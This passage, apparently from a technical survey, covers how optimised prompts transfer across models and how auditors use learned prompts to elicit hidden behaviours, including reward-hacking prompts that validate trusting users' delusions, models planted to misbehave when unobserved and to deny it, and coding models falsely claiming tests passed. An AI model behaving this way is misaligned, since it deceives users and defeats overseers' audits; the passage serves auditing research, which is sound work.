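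Most other tests find that part of the gain carries over. A typical example is *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), which turns records of a model's reasoning into written advice. A model's own prompt raised its score by 3.5 points on average, and another model's prompt raised it by 1.3. Prompts from another model helped on two of the four kinds of task and slightly hurt on the other two. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports smaller gains, and a few losses, when prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 were used on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1.

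*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged optimised prompts among eleven models and tested them on 400 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Prompts taken from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. Marchenko and Somov's gains also failed to transfer on MultiNLI, which is the same kind of task.

A prompt's gain on its own model poorly predicts how well it will work on others. Lesort and colleagues' chess experiment tested 49 pairings of a prompt with a different model, of which 31 improved on the starting prompt, 16 did worse and 2 showed no change. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five of the seven other models worse, while a prompt from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, improved all seven other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts containing worked examples to the shortest version that still worked. It similarly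 found that most of these shortened prompts transferred among six models, but that one model's prompt failed on all five others.

Model size also doesn't consistently predict how well a prompt transfers. In *PMPO* (2025), prompts from large models often did worse on small ones. That paper also concludes that prompts work best on the model they came from, but in its results Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% with its own prompt and 86% with one from Qwen2.5 32B. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) moved learned instructions from a smaller Gemini model to a larger one, which raised the larger model's score on a single task from 72.5% to 80%.

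#### Unreadable prompts and soft prompts

Even garbled strings can work on models they were not optimised for. Melamed and colleagues took 100 strings they had optimised on Vicuna 7B to imitate ordinary prompts and gave them to other models. GPT-4 judged, on a scale from 1 to 3, whether each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 strings, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna. The strings therefore worked about as well on Gemini Pro as on Vicuna.

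The strings were partly readable, though. Each search began from a readable suggestion by GPT-4, and the garbled version of a request for two ways to aerate soil still contains the words "aerate soil". Another model could guess the request from those words and ignore the rest. Running the recognisable words alone would test this explanation. In a separate test with the Pythia models, which differ only in size, strings from large models worked well on small ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. *PMPO* found the reverse for readable instructions.

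A soft prompt can be used with another model only if its vectors fit that model's input. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tried this with a second vision-language model. Mean average precision rose by 0.8 points overall, but it rose by 5.3 points on sports images and fell by 2.9 on industrial ones. The overall gain could easily be due to chance, given how much the study's scores varied between seeds.

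### Later versions of the same model

A new version of a model counts as a different task model, even if it keeps the old name. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) ran fixed prompts that ask a model to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. It counted regressions, which are judgements that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 gave a regression rate of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A regression rate needs to be compared with the rate of corrected judgements, because the upgrade may have fixed more judgements than it broke.

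Behaviour that a prompt doesn't ask for is especially likely to change between model versions. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracked how well versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met individual requirements, such as mentioning customer support. Performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left unstated, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

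When upgrading the model, the engineer should run the starting prompt and the chosen prompt on both versions. Suppose the old version scores 71% with the starting prompt and 78% with the chosen one, and the new version scores 80% and 79%. The chosen prompt's score rose by a point, but the starting prompt is now at least as good. She could search again on the new version, though that may not help. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a team moved a prompt from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and found that it carried over surprisingly well. MIPROv2 then improved the prompt on the team's basic test set, but accuracy fell on a second set of questions.

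### Whether equally good prompts drift apart after a shift

The engineer's five prompts scored similarly on the source data, but they could still differ widely on new data if each run reached that score in a different way. None of these studies measures this directly. Fu and colleagues had the runs needed to measure it but report only averages. The two GEPA prompts for Amharic had almost equal gains on Gemma (6.1 and 5.5 points) but differed by 3.2 points on GPT-4o mini and 2.2 on Qwen3-235B. With only two prompts and intervals this wide, those differences could be due to chance.

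Lu, Wang and colleagues come closest, with their random separators. They searched five times on a news-sorting task, each time with a different worked example in the prompt, and then tried each winning separator with the other four examples. With their own examples, the winners scored between 78% and 83%. With the fifth example, the four separators from the other searches scored 53%, 58%, 73% and 77%, but with the first example, the four from the other searches all scored between 72% and 77%. So this small change to the prompt sometimes spread the scores widely and sometimes didn't. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because each winner's score with its own example is the best of 160, and such maxima vary less than ordinary scores.

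A direct experiment would be fairly cheap:

1. Run the search $R$ times, say ten, with the same settings and new seeds, and freeze the selected prompt from each run.
2. Score all ten prompts and the starting prompt on one source test and several shifted tests of the same size, for instance a harder task, another language and another model.
3. For each test, report the ten gains and their standard deviation $s$.
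4. Remove the part of the spread that comes from the choice of questions. If two prompts give different results on a share $q$ of the $n$ questions, on average, the standard deviation $t$ of their true accuracies is roughly

$$t=\sqrt{s^2-\frac{q}{2n}}$$

Step 4 matters because prompts usually disagree more on hard questions, which widens the measured spread even if the prompts are equally good. Suppose each test has 500 questions. The ten prompts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the source test and 3.5 on the shifted one, with disagreement rates of 10% and 24%. Correcting for disagreement reduces the standard deviations to 1.1 and 3.1 points, so the real differences between prompts have nearly tripled. With ten runs, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the measured standard deviations differ by a factor of about two or more, and here the factor is 2.3.

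The experimenter shouldn't keep only the runs that happened to tie on the source test, since that would make the source spread artificially small. If she wants to study prompts with equal scores, she can match them on half of the source questions and measure their spread on the other half. She should also check whether the prompts that did best on the source test still do best after the shift. If the two rankings are unrelated, she can't use source scores to choose a prompt and will need labelled examples from the new setting.

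## Auditing with learned prompts: what a successful prompt shows

The engineer searches for a prompt to use, while an auditor runs the same kind of search to find out whether any prompt can make a model show an unwanted behaviour. The auditor tries to maximise the elicitation rate, which is the share of test scenarios in which a prompt produces that behaviour.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, gave an early version of this idea. They argue that some harmful behaviours are rare and that people struggle to find examples by hand, because the inputs that trigger them can be counterintuitive. Let $x$ be a prompt, $o$ an output, $f(x)$ the text the model writes when it always picks the most probable token, and $\phi(x,o)$ a score for how well the pair fits the behaviour of interest. The auditor then looks for

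$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x,o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=o$$

If an auditor is worried that a model switches languages, for example, $\phi$ is high when the prompt is in French and the output is in English. The ARCA algorithm changes the prompt and the output together, one token at a time. It found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities. The audited models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, are small and old by now, but the formula still describes well what a successful search proves, which is that a particular model gives a particular output to a particular input. A successful search doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, who will encounter it or where it came from.

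### Four claims that need different evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some input produces the behaviour | One success, confirmed by reading the output |
| This prompt produces the behaviour at a given rate | New scenarios, with several answers to each |
| Ordinary users will meet the behaviour | Realistic inputs in realistic proportions |
| The model had the tendency before the search | The same tests and the same search on a control model |

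A control model resembles the suspected model as closely as possible but lacks the suspected tendency. The best candidate is often a version of the suspected model saved before the training step that the auditor is worried about.

If one run in ten finds a prompt that works, the auditor has shown that some input produces the behaviour, and the nine failed runs don't weaken that result. But she has to say which inputs are allowed. Otherwise the claim is trivial, since almost any model will write an offensive sentence if the prompt asks it to repeat one. For this reason, Jones and colleagues did not allow the prompt and the output to share any tokens when they searched for prompts that lead to a specific output. Soft prompts need a similar qualification. Users can't type them, so a successful soft prompt is relevant to people who have the model's weights but is little evidence of what users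 can do with words.

### An invented example

Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding model claims to have run tests it never ran. She writes 20 scenarios and runs ten prompt searches on them. The best prompt elicits the false claim in 18 of the 20. She then tries that prompt on 100 new scenarios and gets the false claim in 55. Finally, she gives the same prompt and the same new scenarios to a control model that does not make such claims on its own, and gets the false claim in 50. These numbers are invented.

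A successful prompt shows that some input produces the behaviour, provided that the auditor has read the transcripts and the judge hasn't mistaken honest reports for false ones.

The prompt's elicitation rate is about 55% (95% interval 45% to 64%), not the 90% measured in the search. Picking the best of ten finished prompts can't alone explain the drop, because if all ten had a true rate of 55%, the best would reach 18 out of 20 less than 1% of the time. But each run had already chosen its prompt from many candidates using those same 20 scenarios, and the proposer model had probably read some of them. Neither problem affects the 55%, because she froze the prompt before testing it. That rate applies only to scenarios like hers, with this prompt in place.

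She has learned nothing yet about ordinary users, who won't have this prompt in their conversations.

Suppose 18 scenarios produced the false claim only on the suspected model and 13 only on the control. The difference is 5 percentage points, with an interval from about −6 to 16, which gives very little support to the suspicion that the suspected model already had the tendency. If the prompt makes even the control model misbehave half the time, the result mostly reflects the prompt's effect. The auditor could have guessed this by reading the prompt if it contains a sentence such as "always report that the tests passed". The suspected model may still have the tendency, but this test can't show it.

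If the control had produced the false claim in only 10 of the 100 scenarios, the auditor would still need another test. She optimised the prompt on the suspected model, and prompts often lose their effect on a different model, as Marchenko and Somov's did. The low count could therefore mean that the control lacks the tendency or that the prompt doesn't suit it. To find out which, she would have to run the search on the control too, with the same number of runs and the same budget.

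Suppose the ten prompts found on the suspected model average 42% on new scenarios and the ten found on the control average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group. The difference is 22 points, with an interval from about 13 to 31. This would support her suspicion, and she could strengthen the case by running the same comparison for a harmless quirk that neither model should have. If prompts also produce that quirk more easily in the suspected model, it may just be easier to steer.

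### Repeating each test

An elicitation rate of 55 out of 100 can mean that the prompt always works in 55 scenarios and never in the other 45, or that it works about half the time in every scenario. Sampling one answer per scenario can't distinguish these cases, but sampling five can. All 100 scenarios would give five identical results in the first case, compared with only about seven in the second.

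Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, use repeated trials to measure what they call discoverability, the probability that a particular input succeeds on a single try. They generated 384 test inputs and ran each 50 times on GPT-4o at temperature 1. The success rates clustered near zero, but a smaller group of inputs worked fairly often. If each input is tried only once, one audit in ten will count an input that works 10% of the time as successful, and just as many will count an input that works 90% of the time as harmless.

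If an input succeeds with probability $\theta$, someone who tries it $k$ times gets at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-\theta)^k$$

An input with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. This matters when a persistent user can keep retrying. Fifty trials give a fairly precise estimate, with a standard error of about 4 points for a true rate of 10%. But the highest of 384 estimated rates is partly due to luck, so it should be re-estimated with new trials.

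An auditor also shouldn't assume that one learned prompt is typical of the others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that learned strings differ widely in how many unseen requests they work on.

### Whether users would meet the behaviour

A search that optimises only the elicitation rate may return inputs that no user would write, or outputs that the model would almost never produce without help. BLOOM-WILT, an automated auditing pipeline from 2026, searches for examples that are both clear and realistic. An auditor model reads a short description of a behaviour, writes 100 scenarios, and plays the user for three turns in each. A judge model rates how strongly the transcript shows the behaviour, and lowers the rating if the auditor simply asked for it. The auditor revises its approach over several rounds. The pipeline also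 tilts the tested model's sampling towards replies that show the behaviour, but chooses only among tokens to which the model already assigns a reasonably high probability.

Across four small models and eight behaviours, this raised the average rating above the basic pipeline's in 30 of 32 combinations. For Qwen3.5 4B and the behaviour of encouraging self-harm, the average rating rose from 51% to 100%. The replies did not become less natural by the pipeline's own measure, the average probability that the unmodified model gave to each token, which rose from 51% to 56%.

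The 100% comes from rating transcripts that the pipeline steered towards the behaviour, so it's not the rate at which users would see it. Each token in a reply can be quite probable even if the model rarely takes the reply in that direction. A model also invents the scenarios, and some are contrived. The developer gets a plausible transcript, which is useful for diagnosing the problem or training a monitor to catch it.

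Estimating how often users meet a behaviour requires a random sample of real conversations, or a close imitation of one, and does not involve learned prompts. Suppose a reviewer finds the behaviour in 3 of 10,000 sampled conversations. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.006% to 0.088%, or roughly 60 to 880 cases a day for a service with a million daily conversations.

### Revealed or taught

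A learned prompt contains information from the data that guided the search. It may therefore produce a behaviour partly by drawing on what is already in the model's weights and partly by supplying information from that data. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to measure how many facts a language model stores.

#### Facts from a model that knows nothing

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. With handwritten prompts such as "Dante was born in" followed by a blank, BERT got 31.1% of a large set of facts right. When Zhong and colleagues trained a soft prompt for each type of fact, such as place of birth, accuracy rose to 48.6%. The training facts and the test facts were about different people and things, so BERT seemed to know far more than the handwritten prompts had shown.

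Zhong and colleagues then checked how much could be learned from the training facts alone. A simple statistical classifier, without a language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right. It had learned which answers were common (for continents, 72% of the examples were in Antarctica) and which words went with which answers, such as "football" in the name of an organisation that belongs to FIFA. The researchers also trained soft prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which contained no learned facts. These prompts still produced some correct answers, mostly by making the model give the most common answer.

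To separate the two sources, they called a fact easy if either the classifier or a reset copy of BERT fine-tuned on the training facts could predict it, and hard otherwise.

| Prompts | All facts (% correct) | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Searched tokens (AutoPrompt) | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Soft prompts | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

The soft prompts gained 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. Since about 31% of the facts were easy, only about a third of the total gain came from hard facts, where prompt training is less likely to have taught the model the answers. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the split is imperfect, because BERT may have known many of the easy facts already and a better method might predict some of the hard ones from the training data.

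A control model can give a misleading result if it is harder to steer than the suspected model. On the real BERT, the searched prompts for six types of fact produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time, and one of them produced "bishop" for every question about what position someone held. The search had therefore picked up information from the training data. The searched tokens got nothing right on the copy with random weights because that copy was too hard to steer, not because hard prompts can't carry such information. A control model should therefore be as capable as the suspected model and differ only in the tendency under investigation. Two years after these results, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still described it as unclear whether optimised prompts score better because they leak new knowledge into the model.

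#### When the search knows the answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used a much closer control. They studied unlearning, the removal of particular information from a trained model. Auditors had tested it by training a soft prompt to make the model produce the supposedly removed text, and had treated success as proof that the model still contained the text.

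In one test, Chen and colleagues used facts about invented authors, which the original Llama models could not have known. They compared these models with versions trained on the facts and versions that had then supposedly forgotten them. The search for a soft prompt succeeded on all three kinds of model, and the original models were not measurably harder to steer, judged by the length of the soft prompt. Chen and colleagues also made models output strings of random characters. A single vector was enough for 150 characters, although they had to restart some failed runs with a new seed, up to ten times for a string.

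The random strings can't have been in the weights, so the search must have put them into the prompt. A random string of 150 characters from an alphabet of 94 contains about 980 bits of information, and a single input vector for these models has room for far more, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. Since the auditor gave the search the exact text to aim for, getting that text back is no evidence about the model.

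Testing the prompt on new scenarios rules out this kind of copying, because the prompt can't contain answers that weren't available during the search. But the prompt could still give the model a general habit. Zhong and colleagues tested on new facts throughout, and their prompts still benefited from information learned from the training data.

#### Why a soft prompt can do more than text

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied the question in networks small enough to compare with an exact calculation. They trained the networks to predict coin tosses, using a new coin for each sequence and making every possible bias equally likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the best possible estimate of the chance of heads is

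$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

and a well-trained network comes close to it.

A hard prompt for this network is a made-up series of tosses, and it can only have the effect that real tosses would have. Suppose we want the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The closest estimate a six-toss prompt can produce is 2/8, or 25%, from one head and five tails. If the next four real tosses are heads, the estimate rises to 6/12, or 50%, whereas someone who knew the coin's bias would stay at 20%.

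Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt of six vectors made the network predict this coin better than the best series of six tosses did, and about as well as possible. The vectors put the network into an internal state that no series of six tosses could produce. Soft prompts even worked on untrained networks, which had random weights and so no learned behaviour to reveal. They turned these networks into good predictors, especially when the networks were Transformers, the design behind today's language models.

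None of the soft prompts could make the pretrained network predict optimally when the coin was equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Tosses tend to narrow the network's estimate to a single bias, but this task requires it to consider two. Changing the weights solved the problem. Genewein and colleagues also cite Petrov and colleagues, who found that related methods can "elicit skills present in the pretrained model" but not add new ones.

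These results are consistent with each other if what matters is how much the prompt has to add. A coin's bias is a single number and a random string is a short text, so a few vectors can supply either. A new skill, such as translating an unfamiliar language, would take far more. If a prompt makes a model solve difficult problems that the search never saw, most of that ability was probably already in the weights. But many of the behaviours that worry auditors are closer to a coin's bias than to a skill. A capable model can already write "all tests passed", and a prompt only has to make it more likely to write that when it's false. The finding that prompts can't teach new skills therefore doesn't show that a tendency was present before the prompt was added.

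#### A teacher's habits without the teacher's training

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* shows how this works in a large model. Each teacher is a copy of the original model that has had extra reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to earn more reward. The student is the original model with a soft prompt of 256 vectors placed in front of its input. The soft prompt is trained on the teacher's correct answers. In 22 of 23 comparisons on mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks, the student recovered at least 90% of the teacher's advantage over the original model.

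To see what the soft prompt had changed for one mathematics teacher model, the study gave the student and teacher the same written solutions and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities. The soft prompt lowered the average divergence by 86.8%, from 0.225 to 0.030. The student became more likely to write "But" and "Check" and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". Like the teacher, it now checked an intermediate result before moving on.

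Written instructions had almost no effect on the same measure:

| Placed before the problem | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained soft prompt | 86.8 |
| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1 |
| Longer instruction that also asks for a second method and edge cases | 1.6 |
| Neutral instruction to read carefully and answer | 1.1 |
| Higher setting for reasoning effort, no added text | 0.0 |

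The study concludes that the soft prompt does not learn "a message that can be put into words", which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. The soft prompt was trained on the teacher's answers, which is nearly the same as training it to close this gap, while the instructions were not optimised at all. Instructions optimised with a method such as GEPA, using the same examples and target, would be a fairer comparison. The table also compares token probabilities rather than correct answers, so an instruction could have improved the student's mathematics without bringing its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Finally, the analysis covers only one soft prompt and gives no confidence intervals.

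The soft prompt may have taught the student the teacher's behaviour, or only revealed that the student was already capable of it. The student probably already had the mathematical ability, because in a separate test of prompt length, just two vectors (5,760 numbers) recovered 51% of this teacher's advantage, and 32 vectors recovered 90%. These figures are somewhat inflated, since the study picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks. It is less clear whether the prompt revealed or taught the habit of checking. The student could presumably check its work before, since its vocabulary and training surely included examples of checking, but it seldom did so without a prompt trained on thousands of the teacher's answers.

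An auditor can use the student as a ready-made control model because it never had the teacher's reinforcement learning. With the right soft prompt, it still behaves much as if it had. If the teacher's distinctive habit had been lying about test results, a search guided by the teacher's answers could presumably have found a soft prompt that made an honest student lie about them too. An auditor who finds a soft prompt that works this well therefore can't tell from it which of the two models she is testing.

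### Prompts that state a reward hack in plain words

Teaching is a nuisance when the auditor wants to know about the model, but it becomes useful when she wants to know what a scoring system rewards. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this, and the strategy then sits in the weights, where nobody can read it. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), let GEPA learn from the same flawed rewards, so that the strategy would end up in a prompt. They built three settings with deliberate flaws:

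| Setting | How to exploit the reward |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Half the questions include a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward favours following it |
| Users with unfounded or speculative beliefs | The reward favours agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical ones |
| Word chains that the model has to criticise | A grader reads the model's criticism, so admitting flaws lowers the score |

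In the setting with unfounded beliefs, one optimised prompt instructed the model to look through its stored notes on the user, to "debunk" the belief if the user tended to check things with professionals, and to "validate" it if the user tended to follow AI advice without question. Models trained by reinforcement learning behaved similarly, but their written reasoning very rarely mentioned that they were treating trusting users differently.

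Biddulph and Carroll report that the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack in "a significant majority of cases", though not in every run. They also report that equally hack-prone trained models described it less consistently in their reasoning. This held in all three settings. They don't give a count of the runs that described the hack, so it's hard to say how often an auditor who ran GEPA once would miss it.

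They also had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described the hack. The flawed reward generally fell, the hacking rate fell, and performance on the real goal rose. Like the engineer's deletion test, this is good evidence that the deleted text caused the hacking. Sometimes less obvious text remained and still caused some hacking. For example, an instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model confirm users' delusions, even without any instruction to agree with them. A reader looking only for explicit instructions to cheat could easily miss that line.

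A prompt that describes no hack is also weak evidence that the reward is sound. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the task model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the optimised prompts didn't need to include that instruction. Biddulph and Carroll had to reword the task before the hack appeared in the prompts. In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so the trained models may have found strategies that the prompts never described. Showing GEPA examples of a trained model's answers narrowed this gap. It also lets an auditor use the resulting prompt as a partial description of what that model learned.

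A commenter on their work suggested running the optimiser several times with different seeds to see whether the results agree. Agreement isn't necessary for finding flaws in a reward, because one prompt that describes a real exploit is enough reason to fix the scoring. If each run had a 60% chance of stating the exploit, five independent runs would all miss it only about 1% of the time. Runs that share a proposer model aren't fully independent, so the true chance of missing it would be higher. The auditor should read the prompts from all five runs, including the low-scoring ones, since the highest-scoring prompt may not describe the exploit most clearly.

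## Auditing with learned prompts: what an unsuccessful search shows

Suppose the auditor runs ten searches for a prompt that makes the coding model lie about its tests, and none of them works. A single success would have proved that such a prompt exists, but one may still exist after ten failures, because the searches tried only a minute fraction of the possible prompts. The failures are stronger evidence the more often the same search succeeds on a model that does have the behaviour.

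### The arithmetic of restarts

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a success, say an elicitation rate of at least 50% on new scenarios. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that all $R$ runs fail is

$$(1-p)^R$$

If $p$ is 0.1, ten runs will all fail 35% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success requires $0.9^R \le 0.05$, so $R$ must be at least $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.9 \approx 28.4$, which means 29 runs.

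She doesn't know $p$, but she can work out how large it could be before ten failures in a row would be surprising. The 95% upper limit after $R$ failures is $1-0.05^{1/R}$, which is 26% for ten runs.

| Runs, all unsuccessful | Upper limit for $p$ | Chance of this result if $p$ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
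| 299 | 1.0% | practically zero |

From about 20 runs on, the limit is close to $3/R$.

The runs usually share a starting prompt, a proposer model and a set of scenarios, so the limit applies only to further runs that use the same ones. If none of her 20 scenarios contains whatever triggers the lying, all ten runs may fail for that reason, and a hundred more would fail too.

### A limit on the search, not on the model

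The probability $p$ is specific to one search method, budget, objective and model. A proposer that refuses to write prompts about a dangerous topic could give a $p$ of zero for every model, including those that behave badly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose answers to the paper's test prompts showed no sign of a behaviour that a much larger prompt search found.

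This affects how the auditor should divide her runs. Instead of ten runs with one optimiser, she could do five with each of two. If they all fail, the upper limit is 45% for each optimiser, higher than the 26% from ten failed runs with one. But if the first optimiser can't find the behaviour at all, only the runs with the second have a chance of finding it.

A known good solution makes it easier to see how far a run falls short. In the *ADAPT* searches for text that activates a model feature, the reference point is the highest activation found in ordinary text. When a search ends well below that level, the shortfall is due to the search, because ordinary text already activates the feature more strongly.

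The typical gap of 20% between GCG runs from the same starting prompt comes from three runs for each of two starting prompts, on 50 features chosen to include many difficult ones. A starting prompt written by the model beat one made of random tokens in 62% of comparisons, so the starting prompt affected the result but was far from determining it.

A gap of 20 points between the highest and lowest of three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 12. Suppose runs on some feature reach 75% of the reference on average, with that spread, and the auditor counts only 90% or more as a success. About one run in ten would succeed, so a single run would usually fail even on a feature that the search can activate.

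The paper's method develops several groups of prompts separately, which stops the search from filling up with variants of one early success. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 features. It also chooses its starting prompts differently, so the separate groups may account for only part of that advantage.

### Estimating the success rate on planted behaviours

The auditor can estimate $p$ by running her search on models that someone has trained to have a known behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour by fine-tuning on example conversations or on invented documents about the model, and then trained the model not to admit to the behaviour.

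The calibration should use the same optimiser, budget and rule for success as the audit, with scenarios suited to each planted behaviour. The auditor should also check that each behaviour is present. Kane and colleagues selected seven smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3 14B, that showed their planted behaviour clearly enough compared with the original model. The auditor also needs control models with nothing planted. When Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit, it mixed two benign models with three trained to sabotage, and asked the auditor to identify which were which.

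She can't simply borrow a success rate from AuditBench, because its agent had a different job. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a model without knowing what to look for and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if one of the guesses was right. The results do show how much success rates differ between behaviours, even with the same agent and the same tools:

| Planted behaviour | Runs that identified it | Chance that ten runs would all miss it |
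|---|---|---|
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 | practically zero |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 5% |
| Opposition to AI regulation (one model) | 1 of 16 | 52% |
| Average of all behaviours | 35.5% | 1.2% |

The last column applies the restart formula to the measured rates. For the model that opposes AI regulation, ten runs would all fail about half the time, but someone who used only the average would think that ten failures almost rule out a planted behaviour. The first two rows each combine several models, and if some of those are harder than others, the true chance that all ten runs fail is higher than the table shows. It is therefore safer to report the results for the hardest planted behaviours alongside the average.

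Calibrations based on few runs are also imprecise. One success in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 30%. But the agent identified the opposition to regulation in 15 of 16 runs when it had a tool that generated many varied openings for the model's reply, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The calibrated rate also determines how far ten failures should change the auditor's mind. Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance that the coding model had the tendency to lie, and that her search never succeeds on a model without it. After ten failures, the probability is

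$$\frac{0.3\,(1-p)^{10}}{0.3\,(1-p)^{10}+0.7}$$

If $p$ is 0.2, this is about 4%, and she can reasonably turn to other concerns. If $p$ is 0.05, it is still 20%.

#### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models are narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to audit than models whose problems arose more diffusely during ordinary training. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from invented documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which type is more like a future model with a real problem.

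In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in 61 small models using seven training techniques. The behaviours were often harder to detect when the relevant data was mixed into the model's normal training, the more realistic technique, than when they were added afterwards. They looked for the behaviours with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations, so the result applies to prompt searches only by analogy.

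#### Why they may be harder to find

Training can also damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe a model trained to answer "yes" or "no" according to a secret rule about buying cars. Because it had been trained to give one-word answers, it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers. The tool recovered the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

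A planted behaviour may also have an unusually narrow trigger. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies, along with five control models that never misbehaved. They tried ten standard attacks, such as writing the first words of the model's reply for it or asking it to play another character, and collected 100 replies per attack from each model. The unwanted behaviour appeared about as often in the controls as in the models trained to misbehave. An auditor who judged the attacks by these five models would conclude that they are nearly useless, although they might work well on a behaviour with a broader trigger.

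### How much the search has left unfound

The restart formula applies when the auditor has a particular behaviour in mind. In an open-ended audit, she is looking for any problems and needs a rough idea of how many more her search would find if it continued. Suppose 12 runs each find one behaviour. Five find false claims about tests, three find flattery, and the other four each find something that no other run found.

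The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next run will find a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen in exactly one run by the number of runs, which here gives 4/12, or about one third. Four of the 12 runs each found a behaviour that the other 11 missed, so if any of those four had come last, it would have found something new. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes the same problem for a zoologist who records animals on an island and wants to know whether the next one will belong to a new species.

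With 12 runs the estimate is very rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error after $n$ observations is no more than

$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 12 runs and 95% confidence this is 1.55, which guarantees nothing, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take about 2,600 runs. The actual error is usually much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the auditor should take "one third" to mean only that new behaviours are still turning up fairly often.

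If all 12 runs had found the same behaviour, the estimate would be zero, but other behaviours could still account for up to 22% of future runs, by the same calculation as for 12 failures. Runs that find nothing also count in the denominator, so 12 further runs of that kind would make the estimate 4/24, or one sixth per run. The estimate also depends on how finely she sorts the behaviours. If she merged two kinds of flattery that she had seen once each, the number of behaviours seen only once would fall by two. Like the restart limit, the estimate describes what this search would find if it continued, and leaves out anything the search can't reach.

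Planted behaviours allow a more direct check on coverage. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, reports that an agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with each test model. A person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviours, the 95% interval for the share the agent can find is wide, from 35% to 93%.

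The same report shows that combining runs can help less than the restart formula suggests. A single investigating agent found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents did so 42% of the time. If the agents succeeded independently, four would be enough for a 43% chance that at least one found the goal. But the combined system also had to pick out the right answer from many wrong ones, and the agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. An auditor with a learned prompt can recognise success more easily, because she can test the prompt on new scenarios.

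### Training investigators to try something different

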